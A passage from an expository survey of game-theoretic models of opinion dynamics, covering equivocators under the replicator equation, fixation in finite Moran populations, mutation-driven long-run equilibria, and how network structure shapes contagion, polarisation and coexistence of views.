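where *z*₀ is the starting share. So in the long run the share of E falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and not exponentially. With *r* = 0.5 and the two sides level, equivocators need about 21 units of time to fall from 10 per cent to 5, and about 185 to fall to 1 per cent. Getting from there to 0.1 per cent takes another 1,800. A small imbalance between A and B, by contrast, shrinks tenfold about every 4.6 units.

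If people rethink a political view once a year, one unit of time in the model is a year, and the model predicts that the middle will eventually vanish but will still show up in surveys for generations. Even a weak additional influence on equivocators could easily matter more than the pressure that drives them out of the middle.

A second argument, from the average payoff, confirms that the even split is stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that if the two people in a meeting always earn the same, a rest point is stable, and attracts nearby populations, exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the average payoff. Here the average payoff is the average distance between two random people, which works out as

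2(1 − *r*)*x*(1 − *x*) + 2*ry*(1 − *y*).

Each term is largest when its share is one half, so the only maximum is at *x* = *y* = 1/2, which leaves nobody in the middle. Ecologists call the same formula Rao's quadratic entropy and use it to measure the diversity of species or genes. Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, show that this measure can be highest when some categories are missing. By this measure, a population that gains from differing ends up as diverse as possible, with its middle position empty.

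The tie also explains why a more general theorem doesn't prove that the equivocators die out, although they do. Under the replicator equation, an option always dies out if some alternative does better against every possible population. Someone who picked A with probability *r* and B with probability 1 − *r* would do better than an equivocator against other equivocators, but only equally well against A and B. Game theorists say that such a mixture weakly dominates E, and a weakly dominated option may survive, as Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012) point out in *Higher Order Game Dynamics*.

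With same-view payoffs, the expression has the opposite sign, +2*r*(1 − *r*)*z*. The three positions therefore cannot all earn the same while anyone holds E, so no mixture of the three can last. When the two sides are exactly equal in size, the middle position grows as slowly as it shrinks under different-view payoffs, taking about 185 units of time to go from 1 per cent to 10 per cent.

### Adding a preference for one view

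Deng and colleagues then give every A-holder the preference bonus δ in each meeting. With same-view payoffs, if everyone else is an equivocator, an equivocator earns 1 and an A-holder earns *r* + δ. Consensus on E is therefore stable only if δ is less than 1 − *r*, the distance between E and A. If δ equals 1 − *r*, an A-holder earns as much as an equivocator when meeting equivocators and more when meeting other A-holders, so A spreads.

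A halfway compromise is thus stable for any bonus below 0.5, while a compromise with *r* = 0.8 breaks down at a bonus of 0.2. The closer the compromise is to the favoured view, the smaller the bonus needed to convert its supporters fully to that view. Consensus on B remains stable for any δ below 1, because a lone A-holder would earn only the bonus.

A smaller bonus also creates a state in which all three positions have the same payoff. With *r* = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, that payoff is 0.6, and 30 per cent of the population hold A, 50 per cent hold B and 20 per cent are equivocators. The state is unstable, so a small disturbance moves the population away from it.

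With different-view payoffs, the population settles at (1 + δ)/2 for A and (1 − δ)/2 for B, as it does without equivocators. But because of the bonus, an equivocator no longer earns as much as holders of A and B. She earns δ*r* less, so the share of E shrinks exponentially. For example, with δ = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the population settles at 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B. Holders of either view then earn 0.6 and an equivocator earns 0.5, so the share of E falls tenfold about every 23 units of time.

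Both results depend on the assumption that equivocators get none of the bonus, however close they are to A. If the bonus stands for media praise or social prestige, equivocators might well get part of it. If they get a share *r*, in line with their similarity to A, consensus on E is stable for every δ below 1, and the tie under different-view payoffs returns, along with the slow decline.

### How much a half-match is worth

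The tie arises because payoffs change in equal steps along the line. Let *r* = 0.5, and let *m* be the payoff when an equivocator meets someone from either side, which is 0.5 in both tables. If *m* were 0.6 with different-view payoffs, a lone equivocator would earn more than anyone else in an evenly split population, which would then settle at about 43 per cent A, 43 per cent B and 14 per cent E. If *m* were 0.4, equivocators would disappear exponentially. Deng and colleagues' conclusion that the middle cannot survive among people who gain from differing therefore holds only if the payoff for a half-difference is at most half the payoff for a full one.

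With same-view payoffs, how the penalty for disagreement grows with distance also matters. In Deng and colleagues' table the penalty is proportional to distance, but it could also grow with the square of distance, as it does in averaging. Xu and colleagues analyse a general rule that covers both cases. With a squared penalty, *m* becomes 0.75, and an equivocator earns more than an A-holder whenever A leads B by less than 50 percentage points. With a proportional penalty, she earns more only when A's lead is smaller than the share of equivocators.

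*The stability of bi-polarization on dynamical directed graphs* (Wang, Liu and Wu, 2025) gives a related condition for a model in which people also change whom they listen to. People are conservative, neutral or liberal. They copy their contacts but never adopt the opposite view directly, and contacts break off at rates that depend on how far apart the two opinions are. The average duration of a contact serves as the payoff. Two opposed camps are stable only if the payoff from a contact between a camp member and a neutral is less than the average of the payoffs from a contact between people who agree and a contact between people with opposite views.

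Equal steps are exactly on this borderline. In a simulation of 100 people with equal steps, starting with 45 per cent in each camp and 10 per cent neutral, everyone became neutral. When contacts with neutrals broke off more often, the neutrals disappeared and both camps remained. An exact balance between the camps matters less here than in Deng and colleagues' model, because neither camp can win people directly from the other.

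Wang and colleagues also estimated the break-off rates from Twitter data. Their condition correctly implied that the camps would be stable in the 2016 US presidential debates and unstable in the Italian debate on vaccination. Two cases are a weak test, especially because the estimates come from the same networks whose behaviour they are meant to explain.

### Other kinds of middle

The model gives a pair of equivocators the full payoff for agreeing. That makes sense if E is a definite compromise, such as a tax rate halfway between two proposals. It makes less sense for the undecided people Deng and colleagues have in mind, since two people who haven't made up their minds share no view. If such a pair earned only 0.5, with *r* = 0.5, E would lose its advantage at an even split. An equivocator is also sure of 0.5 from either side, while an A-holder gets 1 or 0 depending on whom she meets. The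 model doesn't reward the equivocator's caution, because the replicator equation uses only average payoffs.

A person in the middle may also coordinate fully with both sides, more like a mediator than a moderate. Economists study this in the bilingual game, which *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) presents with two technologies and a third option that is compatible with both but costs extra. Suppose that matching on the better technology pays 1.5, matching on the other pays 1, and compatibility costs 0.05. If the population is evenly split between the two technologies, users of the better one earn 0.75 on average, users of the other earn 0.50, and users of the third option earn 1.20.

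In Deng and colleagues' model, people become equivocators only by copying one, so a population that starts without any never has any. Other models treat the middle as a stage that people pass through. In Mobilia (2011), *Fixation and Polarization in a Three-Species Opinion Dynamics Model*, leftists and rightists don't influence each other, and each side competes for the centrists. The model has no payoffs, but a bias determines whether a centrist and a partisan who meet are more likely to both end up partisans or both end up centrists. In *Engineering polarization* (2026), a liberal who hears a conservative tends to become a moderate, and so does a conservative who hears a liberal. Disagreement therefore creates moderates, though they persist only within a certain range of media influence.

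Deng and colleagues allow one kind of equivocator and leave other kinds to later work. Adding more positions on the line changes little if payoffs still equal similarity or distance. With same-view payoffs, consensus on any position is stable, because only a perfect match gives a payoff of 1. With different-view payoffs, the average distance between two people is still greatest when half the population is at each end.

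Other ways of rewarding difference can allow a middle group to persist. *Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* (Hingu, Mallikarjuna Rao and Shaiju, 2016) describes a game in which people can take any position from −1 to 1. Someone at *p* who meets someone at *q* gets a payoff of 2 − *pq*, which is highest when they stand at opposite ends. The paper gives the population with half at each end as an example of a state that attracts all nearby populations. By the paper's formula, however, that state's advantage over a nearby population is the square of the nearby population's average position. If 49 per cent stand at each end and 2 per cent at 0, the average position is zero and everyone gets a payoff of 2, so the middle group neither grows nor shrinks.

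With less symmetric payoffs, three types can also displace one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such cycles cannot occur with Deng and colleagues' tables, where the average payoff never falls. *Kinetic modeling for evolutionary opinion games with replicator-driven strategies* (Albi, Piu and Reynolds, 2026) finds both lasting coexistence and cycles after adding a "moderate" type. But moderates in that paper are people who are fairly willing to compromise in a discussion, and they can hold any opinion, including an extreme one.

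## Theory: finite populations and the meaning of "the long run"

The replicator equation leaves out chance. In a small group, such as a village or an editorial board, chance can permanently eliminate a view even when its holders have higher payoffs than everyone else.

### The Moran process

The standard model of a finite population is the Moran process, which comes from genetics. The population has a fixed size *N*. At each step, one person's view replaces another's. The first person is picked with probability proportional to her payoff, and the second is picked uniformly at random. The number of people who hold A therefore changes by at most one per step. Below, a round means *N* steps, in which each person is picked for replacement once on average.

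*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that the person being replaced in this process has no choice about the view she takes on, just as offspring cannot choose their parents. The process therefore fits a group whose members leave and whose newcomers pick up the views they hear better than it fits people who weigh up whether to change their minds. The difference seems to matter little for the results here. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2008) compared the Moran process with a rule in which people compare payoffs before copying, and found that takeover times depend on the payoffs in the same way under both, as long as payoffs have only a small influence on copying.

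As long as both views are present, there is some chance, however small, that the next *N* steps all go the same way and leave only one. Given enough time, this will happen, and under copying the lost view cannot return. Every finite population therefore ends in consensus, known as fixation, even if all its members gain from differing. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, state the general rule that all types but one go extinct unless new types enter.

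The argument holds only if people sometimes switch to the view with the lower payoff. Altrock and Traulsen's *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) analyses a variant in which the view with the higher payoff always gains a holder from the other. A population whose members gain from differing then stays next to its coexistence share forever.

### A newcomer among people who like to agree

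Since consensus always comes, the payoffs can only affect which view wins and how long it takes. Antal and Scheuring (2005), in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, worked out both for a single newcomer with view A in a population that otherwise holds B. For each possible number *i* of A-holders, take the payoff of a B-holder divided by the payoff of an A-holder. Let *q*ₖ be the product of the first *k* of these ratios, with *q*₀ = 1. The newcomer's view takes over with probability

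1 / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ₋₁), where *n* = *N*.

If payoffs make no difference, every ratio is 1 and the chance of a takeover is 1/*N*. Takeovers then last *N*(*N* − 1) steps on average, which is 380 for 20 people.

The same-view table with ones and zeros does not work in this process, because a lone A-holder earns nothing and so nobody ever copies her. Everyone needs a positive payoff, so here a match is worth 2 and a mismatch 1. In a group of 20, the lone A-holder's view then takes over about once in 250 attempts, compared with once in 20 if payoffs make no difference. In a group of 100, it takes over about once in 460 million attempts.

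When such a takeover happens, it is quick. In the group of 20 it takes about 230 steps, compared with 380 for a view that spreads by pure chance. In large populations the time grows in proportion to *N* ln *N*. *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments* explains that same-view payoffs always work against a rare view, so the longer it stays rare, the more likely it is to disappear. The attempts that succeed are therefore the ones that got through the early stage fast.

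### Coin tosses among people who like to differ

With different-view payoffs, no baseline is needed. If *i* people hold A, each of them earns 1 from each of the *N* − *i* people who hold B, for a total of *i*(*N* − *i*). The B-holders earn the same total, because every meeting between the two sides pays both people equally. The view that spreads at each step is therefore A with probability one half, whatever the current split, so each step is equivalent to picking someone at random and tossing a fair coin for her view.

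Consensus then requires the coins of all *N* people to show the same side at once. The chance of that halves with each additional person, so the waiting time doubles. The formula also shows this doubling. The payoff ratios are *i*/(*N* − *i*), and their product *q*ₖ is 1 over the binomial coefficient C(*N* − 1, *k*), the number of ways to choose *k* people from *N* − 1. These products are tiny when *k* is near the middle of its range, and they make the takeover time about 2ᴺ steps. That is about 1,200 steps, or 120 rounds, for 10 people and about 1.1 million steps, or 55,000 rounds, for 20 people.

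In the group of 20, the newcomer's view has a 47 per cent chance of being the one that survives. It almost always spreads to about half the group, and after a very long time one of the two views dies out at random.

| Payoffs, in a group of 20 | Chance that a lone newcomer's view takes over | Average length of a takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect on copying | 5% | 380 steps |
| 2 for a match, 1 for a mismatch | 0.4% | 230 steps |
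| 2 for a mismatch, 1 for a match | 21% | 1,200 steps |
| 1 for a mismatch, 0 for a match | 47% | 1,100,000 steps |

The last two rows differ only in the baseline. When everyone earns a baseline payoff, a rare view has less of an advantage and chance matters more. The number of steps still grows exponentially with *N*, and for 100 people the same baseline gives about 1.7 billion. If payoffs hardly affect copying, the two structures give similar results in a small group. Altrock and Traulsen's approximation gives 340 steps for same-view payoffs and 420 for different-view payoffs when the game accounts for a tenth of a person's chance of being copied and the rest is the same for everyone.

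A preference bonus shortens coexistence too. Suppose the people in the last row also get 0.2 for holding A. The group moves to about 60 per cent A, as the replicator equation predicts, but this mixture lasts only about 7,000 steps and ends in consensus on A in all but about one case in 5,000. B rarely spreads from a single newcomer to the whole population, but when it does, the spread takes as long on average as A's. Antal and Scheuring prove that this holds for any payoffs. Any sequence of changes that takes A from one holder to the whole population can be reversed to take B from one holder to the whole population. Reversal multiplies the probability of every sequence by the same factor, so the average length is the same.

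In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, Chalub and Souza (2026) find that, for two-player coexistence games, the eventual fate of a large Moran population matches the replicator equation only if the coexistence share is exactly one half. At any other share, one particular view is nearly certain to win when the population is large. Their comparison covers only final outcomes and leaves out how long the mixture lasts before one view takes over.

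In practice, a large population is never seen to reach the point where one strategy disappears. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) simulated 10,000 individuals with two strategies in a queueing model, starting from an even split. In ten runs of 50,000 steps, the shares settled around the replicator equilibrium and neither strategy disappeared. Because that is only five steps per individual, the runs are evidence that the replicator equation describes how the population approaches the mixture, but the claim that the mixture then lasts rests on the mathematics.

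The same division of timescales holds with more than two types. In *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026), two types on opposite sides of the equilibrium coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size. If both are on the same side, one disappears in a time proportional to population size.

### Occasional random changes of view

In the models so far, a view that died out could never return. But real groups take in new members, and people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to what anyone around them gains. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added such changes, which they call mutations, and let them continue forever. The population then never settles permanently, so its long-run behavior is described by the share of time it spends in each state.

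In a group of ten people with same-view payoffs and a preference bonus of 0.3 for A, the tipping share is 35 per cent. In each round everyone takes the best response to the group's current split, and then each person has a one in ten chance of switching views by accident. A group that agrees on B needs at least four accidents in the same round to move to A, which happens about once in 78 rounds. A group that agrees on A needs at least seven to move back, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds. The group therefore spends more than 99.9 per cent of its time at or near consensus on A, whichever view it started with. In general, when accidents are rare, a group spends most of its time at or near consensus on the view with the lower tipping share, which is the risk-dominant one.

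The result is much less useful for larger groups. With 100 people, the easier crossing needs 36 accidents at once and happens about once in 350 billion rounds.

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, argue that the waiting time depends heavily on where the randomness comes from. In their model, a person drops a view when its payoff disappoints her and then copies someone at random, with a small chance of copying wrongly. A single mistake can bring back a view that nobody holds, and noisy copying can then spread it through the population. Their example has 100 people and a mistake rate of one in a thousand, and a view becomes the best response once a third of the people hold it. The expected wait is about 3 × 10⁵ units of time, compared with 1.7 × 10⁷² in the model of Kandori and colleagues.

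Noisy copying can also change which view prevails. Under best response, only the number of accidents needed to tip the population matters. Under copying, the population has to move away from a consensus step by step while being pulled back towards it, so the strength of that pull matters too. In one of Binmore and Samuelson's examples, the tipping share is one half, so counting accidents favours neither view. But people who hold the first view never drop it when everyone around them agrees, whereas people who hold the second drop it half the times they reconsider, even at consensus. The population therefore spends more time on the first view, by a factor that grows like (4/3)ᴺ, or about 300 for 20 people.

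In the Moran process with very rare new views, the time a group spends at each consensus is proportional to the chance that a newcomer with that view takes over. With payoffs of 2 for matching and 1 for mismatching, and a bonus of 0.2 for A, consensus on A is about 12 times as common as consensus on B in a group of 20, and about 390,000 times as common in a group of 100. These figures assume that both views turn up by accident equally often. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* gives the condition for unequal rates, which multiplies the ratio of the takeover chances by the ratio of the rates. In the group of 20, B would be the more common consensus if people stumbled on it 13 times as often as on A. An outlet that keeps reintroducing an unpopular view could therefore change the long-run outcome in a small group without making the view any more rewarding to hold.

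Under different-view payoffs, accidents have the opposite effect and protect the mixture of views. If one copy in a thousand in the coin-toss example comes out as the opposite view, a group of 10 spends about half its time in complete agreement, although all its members would rather differ. This is because about 1,000 steps pass after each accidental consensus before a dissenter appears. A group of 20 agrees completely only 0.1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people, the share holding A is between 47 and 53 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

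The long-run result therefore depends on how large the group is and how rare accidents are, and when both are taken to their limits, it depends on which limit is taken first. If the accident rate goes to zero first, the population is always at one consensus or the other, whereas if the population size goes to infinity first, the population is always at the mixture. Binmore and Samuelson prefer the second order as the more useful model. The first result applies only if accidents are extraordinarily rare. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) quotes a bound of order e⁻ᴺ/√*N* for coexistence games, which for 20 people is about one in two billion.

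### Which long run applies to opinions

Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four periods. In the short run the population has barely moved from where it started, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run it reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it started. In the ultralong run, random shocks have moved it between equilibria enough times that its history no longer matters. Kandori and colleagues use the name "long-run equilibrium" for what Binmore and Samuelson would place in the ultralong run, so their result is easy to overinterpret.

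For a town or a country, the ultralong run seems irrelevant. If people reconsider a political view once a year, even 20 people who gain from differing would take about 55,000 years to agree by accident. The predictions of the replicator equation therefore apply to populations as large as a town or a country. A national consensus doesn't show that the winning view has the lower tipping share, since it may have won only because of an early lead.

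In a committee as small as ten, members who like to differ and who reconsider their opinions once a week would reach consensus by chance after a little over two years on average. A small committee whose members like to agree could plausibly switch from one shared view to another while it exists.

The waiting times for large groups also assume that accidents happen to people independently. Binmore and Samuelson mention that something in the environment could instead disturb many people at once, but leave this for later work. Such shared disturbances are probably more realistic for opinions. A scandal that makes 40 per cent of a population change sides in the same week does what independent accidents would take billions of rounds to do. The best guess about when a large consensus will flip then depends on how often such events occur, which the payoffs do not determine. How quickly the change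 spreads also depends on whether people meet at random, as all these models assume, or mostly hear from the same few neighbours.

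## Theory: who meets whom

Most people discuss politics, clothes and software with the same few friends, relatives and colleagues. A network model represents each person as a point and joins two people with a link if they regularly meet. A person still holds one view at a time, but her payoff now comes only from her neighbours, the people she is linked to. Her best response is the view that most of her neighbours hold if she gains from agreeing, and the view that fewer of them hold if she gains from differing.

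### Why revision stops

Suppose Ana holds A and has five neighbours, two with A and three with B. With same-view payoffs, switching to B raises her payoff from 2 to 3. Her switch doesn't affect links between other people, so the number of links joining people who agree also rises by one across the whole network. Every improving switch adds at least one such link, so people who revise one at a time must stop after at most as many switches as there are links. With different-view payoffs, every improving switch adds at least one link joining people who disagree, so revision stops for the same reason.

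Game theorists call such a quantity a potential. For the general table of payoffs, Bramoullé gives it as

(*a* − *d*) · (number of links between two A-holders) + (*b* − *c*) · (number of links between two B-holders).

The game's potential is a quantity that rises whenever someone gains by switching views. If each link gives a payoff of one or zero, the potential is the number of links between people who agree when people gain from agreeing, and minus that number when they gain from differing. People may also have different thresholds, meaning the number of neighbours it takes to change their view. *Networked Anti-Coordination Games Meet Graphical Dynamical Systems* proves that even with different thresholds, people who gain from differing stop after at most three times as many switches as there are links.

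The argument assumes that people count only others' opinions, not their own. Suppose a woman wants to be in the minority in a group of three made up of herself and her two neighbours, one of whom holds A and the other B. If she holds A, she counts two As and switches to B. Then she counts two Bs and switches back, so she never settles. The argument can also fail when people who like to match are linked to people who like to differ.

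### Two groups that never agree

In one example, twelve people are split into two groups of six. Each person is linked to everyone else in their own group, and a single link joins one member of the first group to one member of the second. Everyone in the first group holds A and everyone in the second holds B.

With same-view payoffs, ten of the twelve people meet only those who agree with them. The two people on the connecting link each have five neighbours who agree and one who does not, so they earn 5 and would earn 1 by switching. Nobody switches, so the two groups disagree permanently. If all twelve met one another instead, each person would meet five who agree and six who disagree. The first person to reconsider would switch, and the rest of her old side would follow.

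If everyone agreed, the two groups would have 31 agreeing links instead of 30, but no one can get there alone. At least three members of one group would have to switch sides by accident at about the same time before the other three had a reason to join them.

A preference bonus can also end the division, but it has to be large. If A-holders get an extra δ in every meeting, the B-holder on the connecting link earns 5 with B and would earn 1 + 6δ with A, so she switches only if δ is above 2/3. Each of her five companions then has one A-holder among five neighbours, and at that bonus they switch too. In an evenly split, well-mixed population, any bonus would lead everyone to choose A.

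Such divisions may not last in the very long run. Bramoullé cites a result by the economist Peyton Young about people who occasionally make mistakes, but do so less often when they would lose more. When mistakes are rare, the population spends most of its time in the state with the highest potential. With same-view payoffs, that state is consensus on the risk-dominant view, whatever the network. The network then affects how long a division lasts, but not which view prevails. If all mistakes are equally likely, however much people lose by them, the network can also affect which view prevails.

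When the same twelve people gain from holding different views, each of the two groups settles at three A-holders and three B-holders, so the groups have the same mix of views and the disagreement is within them.

### Rings, triangles and the maximum cut

Four people in a ring can all differ from both their neighbours by alternating A, B, A, B. Each then earns 1 from every meeting, whereas the average payoff in a well-mixed population is at most 1/2 when people gain from differing.

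Five people in a ring, each holding view A or view B, cannot all differ from both neighbors. If the views run A, B, A, B, A, the first and last people sit next to each other and both hold A, so at most four of the five links can join people who differ. In a triangle, at most two of the three links can. Any network that contains a ring with an odd number of people has the same problem.

Revision still stops in the ring of five, because each of the two people who agree also has a neighbour who differs, and would earn 1 with either view. It would not stop if the links ran only one way. Suppose Ana wants to differ from Ben, Ben from Cal, and Cal from Ana, and none of them cares about anyone else. At least two of the three always hold the same view, and one of those two wants to differ from the other, so someone always wants to switch.

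Finding the state with the most disagreeing links means splitting the people into two sets so that as many links as possible run between the sets. Computer scientists call this the maximum-cut problem. It is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In *Anti-coordination and social interactions* (2007), Bramoullé concludes that there is probably no simple formula for the best state. He borrows the word "frustration" from physics for the smallest possible number of agreeing links. This number is 0 for the ring of four, 1 for the ring of five and 12 for the two groups of six.

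People who revise one at a time stop when no one can gain by switching alone. They may therefore stop well short of the maximum cut. In the ring of four, they can get stuck at A, A, B, B, where everyone earns 1 and would still earn 1 after switching, although everyone would earn 2 if A and B alternated. But when revision stops, everyone differs from at least half of her neighbours, so at least half of all links join people who differ.

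The network can also change what a preference bonus for A does. On a star, one person in the centre is linked to everybody else, and the others are linked only to the centre. Everyone at the edge does the opposite of the centre, so A ends up with either one holder or all but one, and a bonus below 1 doesn't change this. On a long ring, B always keeps at least a third of the people, because nobody whose two neighbours both hold A would stay with A. In a well-mixed population, a bonus of 0.99 would leave B with half of one per cent.

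Bramoullé finds networks on which a bonus for A reduces the number of people who hold it. Suppose ten people are all linked to one another, and each also has three followers with no other links. Every follower holds the opposite opinion to the person she follows. Without a bonus, the state with the highest potential has five of the ten on A, so A has 5 + 15 = 20 holders out of 40. With a bonus of 0.2, six of the ten hold A and their 18 followers hold B. The other four hold B and their 12 followers hold A, so the total for A falls to 6 + 12 = 18.

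### How far a view can spread from a few people

Suppose that nearly everyone holds B, that people have same-view payoffs, and that A has a tipping share of 40 per cent. In a well-mixed population of 1,000, A needs more than 400 holders to spread. If people stand in a line and each meets only the person on either side, two holders are enough. The next person along adopts A because 50 per cent of her neighbours hold it, and then the person beyond her does the same.

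In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) studied this kind of spread on infinite networks where everyone has a limited number of neighbours. He defined a network's contagion threshold as the largest tipping share at which a view can spread from some finite group to everybody.

| Network | Contagion threshold |
| --- | --- |
| A line, two neighbours each | 1/2 |
| A square grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 |
| A square grid, eight neighbours each (including diagonals) | 3/8 |
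| A line of groups of six, each person with a link to all of her own group and to one person in each group next door | 1/7 |
| A hierarchy in which everyone has three subordinates | 1/4 |

The figure for the first grid comes from the straight edge of a large square block of A-holders, where someone just outside the block has one A-holder among her four neighbours. If diagonal neighbours also count, she has three among eight, and as neighbourhoods on the grid grow larger the threshold approaches 1/2.

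No network has a threshold above 1/2, so a view can take over from a small group only if its tipping share is at most 1/2. If people adopt a view only when more than half of their neighbours hold it, each new adopter has more links to people who hold it than to people who do not. Each adoption therefore reduces the number of links between the two sides. That number was finite at the start, so the spread must stop.

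A group whose members mostly meet one another can block a view from spreading. Morris calls a group *p*-cohesive if each member has at least a share *p* of her neighbours inside it. If the tipping share for A is *q*, A can never spread into a group of B-holders with cohesion above 1 − *q*, because no member ever meets enough A-holders. Morris proves that on these infinite networks cohesive groups are the only obstacle to contagion. The groups of six above have a cohesion of 5/6, so A could spread into them only if its tipping share were below 1/6, which requires a bonus above 2/3.

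On the grid where each person has four neighbours, both views can last when the tipping share is 40 per cent. Four A-holders in a two-by-two block each have two neighbours with A, so they keep it. Everyone around the block has at most one neighbour with A, so they keep B. In a well-mixed population, four A-holders among thousands would soon switch to B.

Morris shows that when two views have equal payoffs, an equilibrium with both always exists if the network has "low neighbour growth". This means that the number of people within *k* steps of someone grows more slowly than exponentially, as it does when people's friends tend to know one another. He uses the psychologist Stanley Milgram's estimate that Americans had about 500 acquaintances each to show how much this growth can vary. If no one's acquaintances overlapped, three steps would reach 125 million people, more than half the population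 at the time. If Americans stood in a circle and each knew the nearest 250 on either side, two people picked at random would typically be 200,000 steps apart. Milgram found a typical distance of about five steps, so acquaintance is much closer to the first case. The number of people reachable through close friends grows more slowly, and close friendship probably matters more for opinions.

How A-holders are scattered at the start also matters. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi for the grid with four neighbours. It suggests that if each person independently starts with A with some small probability, A will take over whenever its tipping share is below 1/2, although it cannot spread from any finite group when that share is above 1/4.

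### Local meetings and speed

The previous estimates for the ultralong run assumed that everyone meets everyone. Under that assumption, a group of 100 with a tipping share of 35 per cent took about 350 billion rounds to move from B to A. If the same 100 people form a ring and meet only their neighbours, with the same one in ten chance of an accident, two neighbouring accidents are enough to start the move, and on average one such pair occurs per round. A then spreads by one person on each side per round and reaches everyone within about 50 rounds. A longer ring would not need more time, because A would have more places to start.

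As Morris recounts, the economist Glenn Ellison used an argument of this kind in 1993 to show that people on a line reach the risk-dominant view very quickly. The long waiting times that made the ultralong run seem irrelevant for a town or a country therefore depend on random mixing. They are much shorter when people have few, local contacts and one view has an advantage.

Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The Spread of Innovations in Social Networks*, found that a new behaviour takes hold much more slowly on networks full of long-range links than on networks shaped by geography. The opposite is true of an infectious disease, because one infected contact can pass it on and a distant link can carry it to a new area. A view with a tipping share spreads to a person only when several of their contacts hold it, and distant links scatter its holders among people who each know only one of them. Behaviour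 that spreads fast at first must reach players who, in Morris's words, "do not interact much with each other", and it stops spreading there.

A few long-range links need not prevent contagion. Morris describes a network in which most of a person's neighbours are local and a few belong to a hierarchy that spans the whole population. The number of people within reach grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the contagion threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1/2.

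### When actions and opinions have separate links

People do not always act on their opinions, and they may see what strangers do but discuss it only with friends. In the model by Liang and colleagues, a person observes actions over one set of links and hears opinions over another. Her action is +1 or −1, and her opinion can lie anywhere in between.

Her payoff has three parts. She gains either by matching her neighbours' actions or by differing from them. She loses by holding an opinion far from her neighbours' opinions, with the same squared penalty as when averaging is treated as a game. She also loses by acting against her own opinion, again with a squared penalty. The three parts have weights λ(1 − β), (1 − λ)β and λβ, where λ and β are between 0 and 1. A larger β gives more influence to opinions, and a larger λ gives more to actions.

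Write *X* for the average action of her neighbours and *Y* for their average opinion. If neither action has a built-in advantage, her best response is to take action +1 when

±(1 − β)*X* + 2β(1 − λ)*Y*

is positive, with a plus sign if she likes to match actions and a minus sign if she likes to differ. Her new opinion is (1 − λ)*Y* plus λ times her new action, so people bring their opinions partly into line with what they do.

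If people like to match actions, consensus is always an equilibrium. Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues (2022) showed in *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* that two opposed camps can also last. Enough links inside each camp can sustain them, even without hostility between the camps. Liang and colleagues later extended this work. The 2022 model can also produce pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think and may keep up a norm that most of them dislike.

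If people like their actions to differ, the population still settles when its members revise at different times. Liang and colleagues state the condition for consensus as a limit on how much weight a person gives to her neighbours' actions. These weights always add up to 1, however, so the network drops out and the condition becomes

1 − β < 2β(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.7, consensus is possible if β is above 0.625. In that consensus, everybody goes to the same crowded restaurant because they all think it is better, and acting against that opinion would bother them more than the queue does.

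The network matters for polarised states, in which each camp acts on its own opinion. Liang and colleagues give conditions under which two camps are certain to stay as they are. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, the condition for people who like to match is that they get more than 66 per cent of their influence from their own camp. For people who like to differ, it is less than 9 per cent. These conditions are conservative because they cover any initial strength of opinion. Once opinions have settled, if everyone gets the same share of influence from her own camp, it is enough for that share to be above one half for people who like to match and below one half for people who like to differ.

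A polarised population may consist of two groups that rarely meet, or of people who mostly meet the other side. To tell these cases apart, we need to know who meets whom as well as how each person acts.

A less cohesive camp can lose its members to the other. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the camp that favours +1 wins everyone over if its members get more than 62 per cent of their influence from one another and members of the other camp get less than 38 per cent from their own camp. Liang and colleagues simulated two camps of 15 people that met these conditions, and all 30 ended at +1. They suggest that public authorities could reduce polarisation by encouraging discussion between circles, but say that the model still needs rigorous testing against data. The advice would do harm if people liked to differ, because links between the camps would then keep them apart.

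### When people choose whom to listen to

In all the networks so far, the links stay fixed. On social media, people often add or drop contacts much faster than they change their opinions. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Opinions with few disciples can win in the dynamical directed networks*, model this with links that run one way, from a listener to the person she listens to. Occasionally someone adopts the view of a random person she listens to. Between these updates, links break with probabilities that depend on the views of the two people they connect, and one of the two then finds a new partner at random.

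Nobody in this model receives a payoff. But if links change much faster than views, the share of each view follows the replicator equation, as if people were playing a game. Suppose that a link breaks with these probabilities when it comes up for review:

| | Listens to an A-holder | Listens to a B-holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-holder | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B-holder | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The payoff for A against A is then 0.6/0.3 = 2, the payoff for B against B is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and both mixed payoffs are 1, so this is a coordination game. If links between people who disagree break more easily than links between people who agree, the population behaves as if people gained from agreeing, and it reaches consensus. If the reverse is true, it behaves as if people gained from differing, and the views coexist.

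In the example, the tipping share for A is 3.5/4.5, or 78 per cent. Wang and Wu started a simulation with 75 per cent of people holding A. At that point, an A-holder had about 11 per cent more listeners than a B-holder, yet B won. This happened because about 90 per cent of the people who listened to A-holders already held A, while half of those who listened to B-holders held A and could still change their minds.

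A count of followers can therefore mislead about which view is growing. The two measures agree if a link between people with opposite views is equally likely to break whichever of them is the listener. If the probability of keeping the broken link also differs between them, the population can end in more than one way. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, everyone adopts B if A starts below 29 per cent, everyone adopts A if it starts above 89 per cent, and the population splits evenly if A starts anywhere in between.

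### Noisy choices and magnets

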